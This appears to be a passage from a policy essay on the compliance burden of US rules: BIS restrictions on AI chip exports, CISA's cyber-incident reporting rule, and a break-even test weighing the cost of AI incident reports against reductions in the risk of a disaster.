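Two Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rules on chip exports cover some of the same companies, but they work through licences. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, published in January 2025, required a licence to export certain advanced chips anywhere in the world. Its main compliance date was 15 May 2025, according to GAO. BIS announced that month that it would not enforce the rule. A year later, GAO decided that this announcement was a rule under the Congressional Review Act and could not formally take effect until BIS submitted it, as Holland & Knight (2026) reported.

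BIS finally rescinded the framework in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the interim rule that set the 12,000,000 threshold. The rule has been in force since 19 November 2026 and requires a licence to send advanced chips to data centres that supply significant computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. It also requires licences for five more countries, including Malaysia and Brazil. Data centres that already serve such companies have 90 days to obtain a licence.

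The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) estimates that its standard licence application form takes 29.7 minutes to complete. It repeated this figure in *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), a rule on a different subject. At that rate, 1,000 applications would take 495 hours, less than half the time one company would spend each year under the rebuilt AI estimate.

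Half an hour may be enough to fill in the form, but it is hardly enough to gather the information required. The November rule calls for exporters and data centres to do "robust due diligence" on their customers, including on indirect owners. An operator with several linked data centres has to add up the computing power that all of them supply to covered customers. BIS might treat some of this work as customary, since exporters already check their buyers. But tracing customers' parent companies would be new work for an operator that never had to do it before.

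Another rule shows the same gap. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), changed how the agency reviews applications to sell certain chips to China. BIS expected about 100 more applications and 28.3 more burden hours a year, according to PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*. If that summary is right, the average is 17 minutes per application. Yet exporters have to give BIS a list of intended remote users in eight places, including China and Russia, and verify the buyer's physical security. Nobody could do that in 17 minutes, so most of the work must be counted under another approval or missing from the estimate.

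Johnson (2026) reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that BIS issued the November rule without prior notice and comment. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, so companies will be applying for licences before BIS has read their objections to the burden.

### Estimates for cyber incidents

Complying with a reporting rule can also cost far more than preparing the reports. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) requires companies in sectors such as energy and finance to report significant cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, proposed the detailed rule in April 2024.

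CISA estimated that the rule would cover 316,244 organisations and produce 210,525 reports through 2033, according to CRN's *CISA*, a trade news article. That is about two reports for every three organisations. King & Spalding's *Department of Homeland Security Proposes Rule for Reporting of Cyber Incidents* gives CISA's estimate of the cost to the public and private sectors as more than $2.6 billion, or about $12,000 per report.

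Most of that money cannot be for writing the report. CISA has a separate form for incidents that organisations report under its other powers, and it expects a first report to take 3 hours and an update 7.5 hours. PolicyRisk lists 26,000 respondents, 198,250 hours a year and a cost of $8,870,611, or about $45 an hour. At that rate, even ten hours of writing per incident would cost a respondent only about $450.

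The rest of the CIRCIA cost includes the government's own work, keeping data after an incident, and reading the rule. Every covered organisation has to read it, including the many that will never have an incident to report. An AI incident rule that applied to all AI companies would also make many companies read it that would never have anything to report. The 2024 proposal largely avoided this by setting thresholds that few companies could reach.

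The CIRCIA rule is also late. Congress set a deadline of October 2025, and a regulatory filing moved the expected date to May 2026. PwC's *Cyber reporting for critical infrastructure* reports that the rulemaking is still under way and that CISA held town halls to ask how to narrow the rule's scope and reduce its burden. Much of the earlier feedback concerned scope, unclear definitions and the work of reporting, which were also the main complaints about the AI rule.

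### A break-even test

An estimate in hours makes it possible to work out how useful the reports would have to be to justify the burden, although the PRA does not require an agency to prove that a collection is worth its cost. This approach is sensible when an agency can estimate a rule's cost but not its benefit. The Commerce Department, for example, lacked the data to put a value on the attacks its cloud proposal would prevent.

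At $150 an hour, 18,000 hours cost $2.7 million. The rate is close to twice a lawyer's median wage and falls between the department's $118 and $157. Now suppose that the reports slightly reduce the yearly chance of an AI disaster that would cost $1 trillion. They pay for themselves if

reduction in probability × $1 trillion ≥ $2.7 million

so the reduction has to be at least 0.0000027, or 2.7 in a million per year. The table gives the same threshold for smaller losses and other totals. The 48,000 hours include one new red-team exercise a year at each company.

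| Size of the loss | 6,750 hours ($1.0 million) | 18,000 hours ($2.7 million) | 48,000 hours ($7.2 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 101 in a million | 270 in a million | 720 in a million |
| $100 billion | 10 in a million | 27 in a million | 72 in a million |
| $1 trillion | 1.0 in a million | 2.7 in a million | 7.2 in a million |

Whether these small reductions are plausible depends on how likely the disaster is without the reports. If the chance is 1 in 1,000 a year, the reports have to reduce it by 0.27 percent to break even, which is a modest requirement. If it is 1 in 100,000, they have to reduce it by 27 percent, which is a lot to expect from reporting. If it is 1 in a million, the rule would not break even if it removed the risk entirely.

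The total should also include the government's costs. Ten officials working full time on the reports, at the $102.30 an hour that the department used for its cloud rule, would cost about $2.1 million a year. That raises the total to $4.8 million and the required reduction to 4.8 in a million. Cutting this spending would be a mistake, because the reports can reduce risk only if someone reads them.

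The test is more useful for comparing two versions of the rule. Requiring quarterly reports instead of one 250-hour report a year adds 11,250 hours and about $1.7 million in costs. To justify that cost against a $1 trillion loss, the three additional reports have to reduce the risk by a further 1.7 in a million. They might do so if models change a lot within a year, because an annual report could arrive after a dangerous model was already in use. They probably would not if most repeated the previous quarter's answers.

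### Objections to the test

The reports may not reduce risk at all. For them to reduce it, a company has to report something the government did not know, an official has to notice it, the government has to act, and the action has to work. Suppose, using invented but not absurd numbers, that the disaster has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year and the reports lead to a successful intervention in one case out of 1,000. The reports would then reduce the annual chance of disaster by one in a million, which fails the test.

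BIS described this path in little detail. Most of the uses it listed in the preamble concern the defence industry, such as deciding whether to stimulate development of certain models or whether a model is secure enough for military products. Those uses may be worthwhile, but a test based on avoided disasters does not measure them.

Critics of the cloud proposal made the same complaint. *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, objected that the government had not given clear evidence of why the rule was needed or how it would work. Feldgoise and Dohmen supported the identity checks but wanted BIS to explain the risk that monitoring AI training was meant to address. They advised BIS to delay the monitoring until allied countries adopted similar rules.

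The test is also too easy to pass when the assumed loss is $1 trillion, because almost any inexpensive form would pass, even one that duplicated another form. An agency could justify fifty reports by claiming that each reduces the probability of the loss by a few in a million, without showing that any of them worked.

The second objection is that the largest costs may not be paperwork. Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 averaged about $850 million a week. If preparing a report delayed a product that brought in 1 percent of that revenue by one week, the company would lose up to $8.5 million in sales, more than three times the yearly paperwork cost for all 15 companies. The loss would be smaller because some of those sales would only be delayed.

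Rules can also drive business elsewhere. Feldgoise and Dohmen warned that imposing reporting duties only on American cloud providers could push AI developers, honest or not, towards foreign ones. ITIF feared that even the appearance of government interference would harm American providers. These concerns apply less to the 2024 reporting rule, because an American developer would have had to report a large training run wherever it rented its chips. A foreign developer could still have reason to avoid American cloud companies if it expected them to pass on information about its work.

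A leak is probably the most serious of these costs. The reports would put several companies' secrets in one place. If there were a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a theft that caused $10 billion of damage, the expected cost would be $10 million a year, nearly four times the cost of the paperwork. A theft could also make the disaster in the break-even test more likely, so the reports could add to the risk they were meant to reduce.
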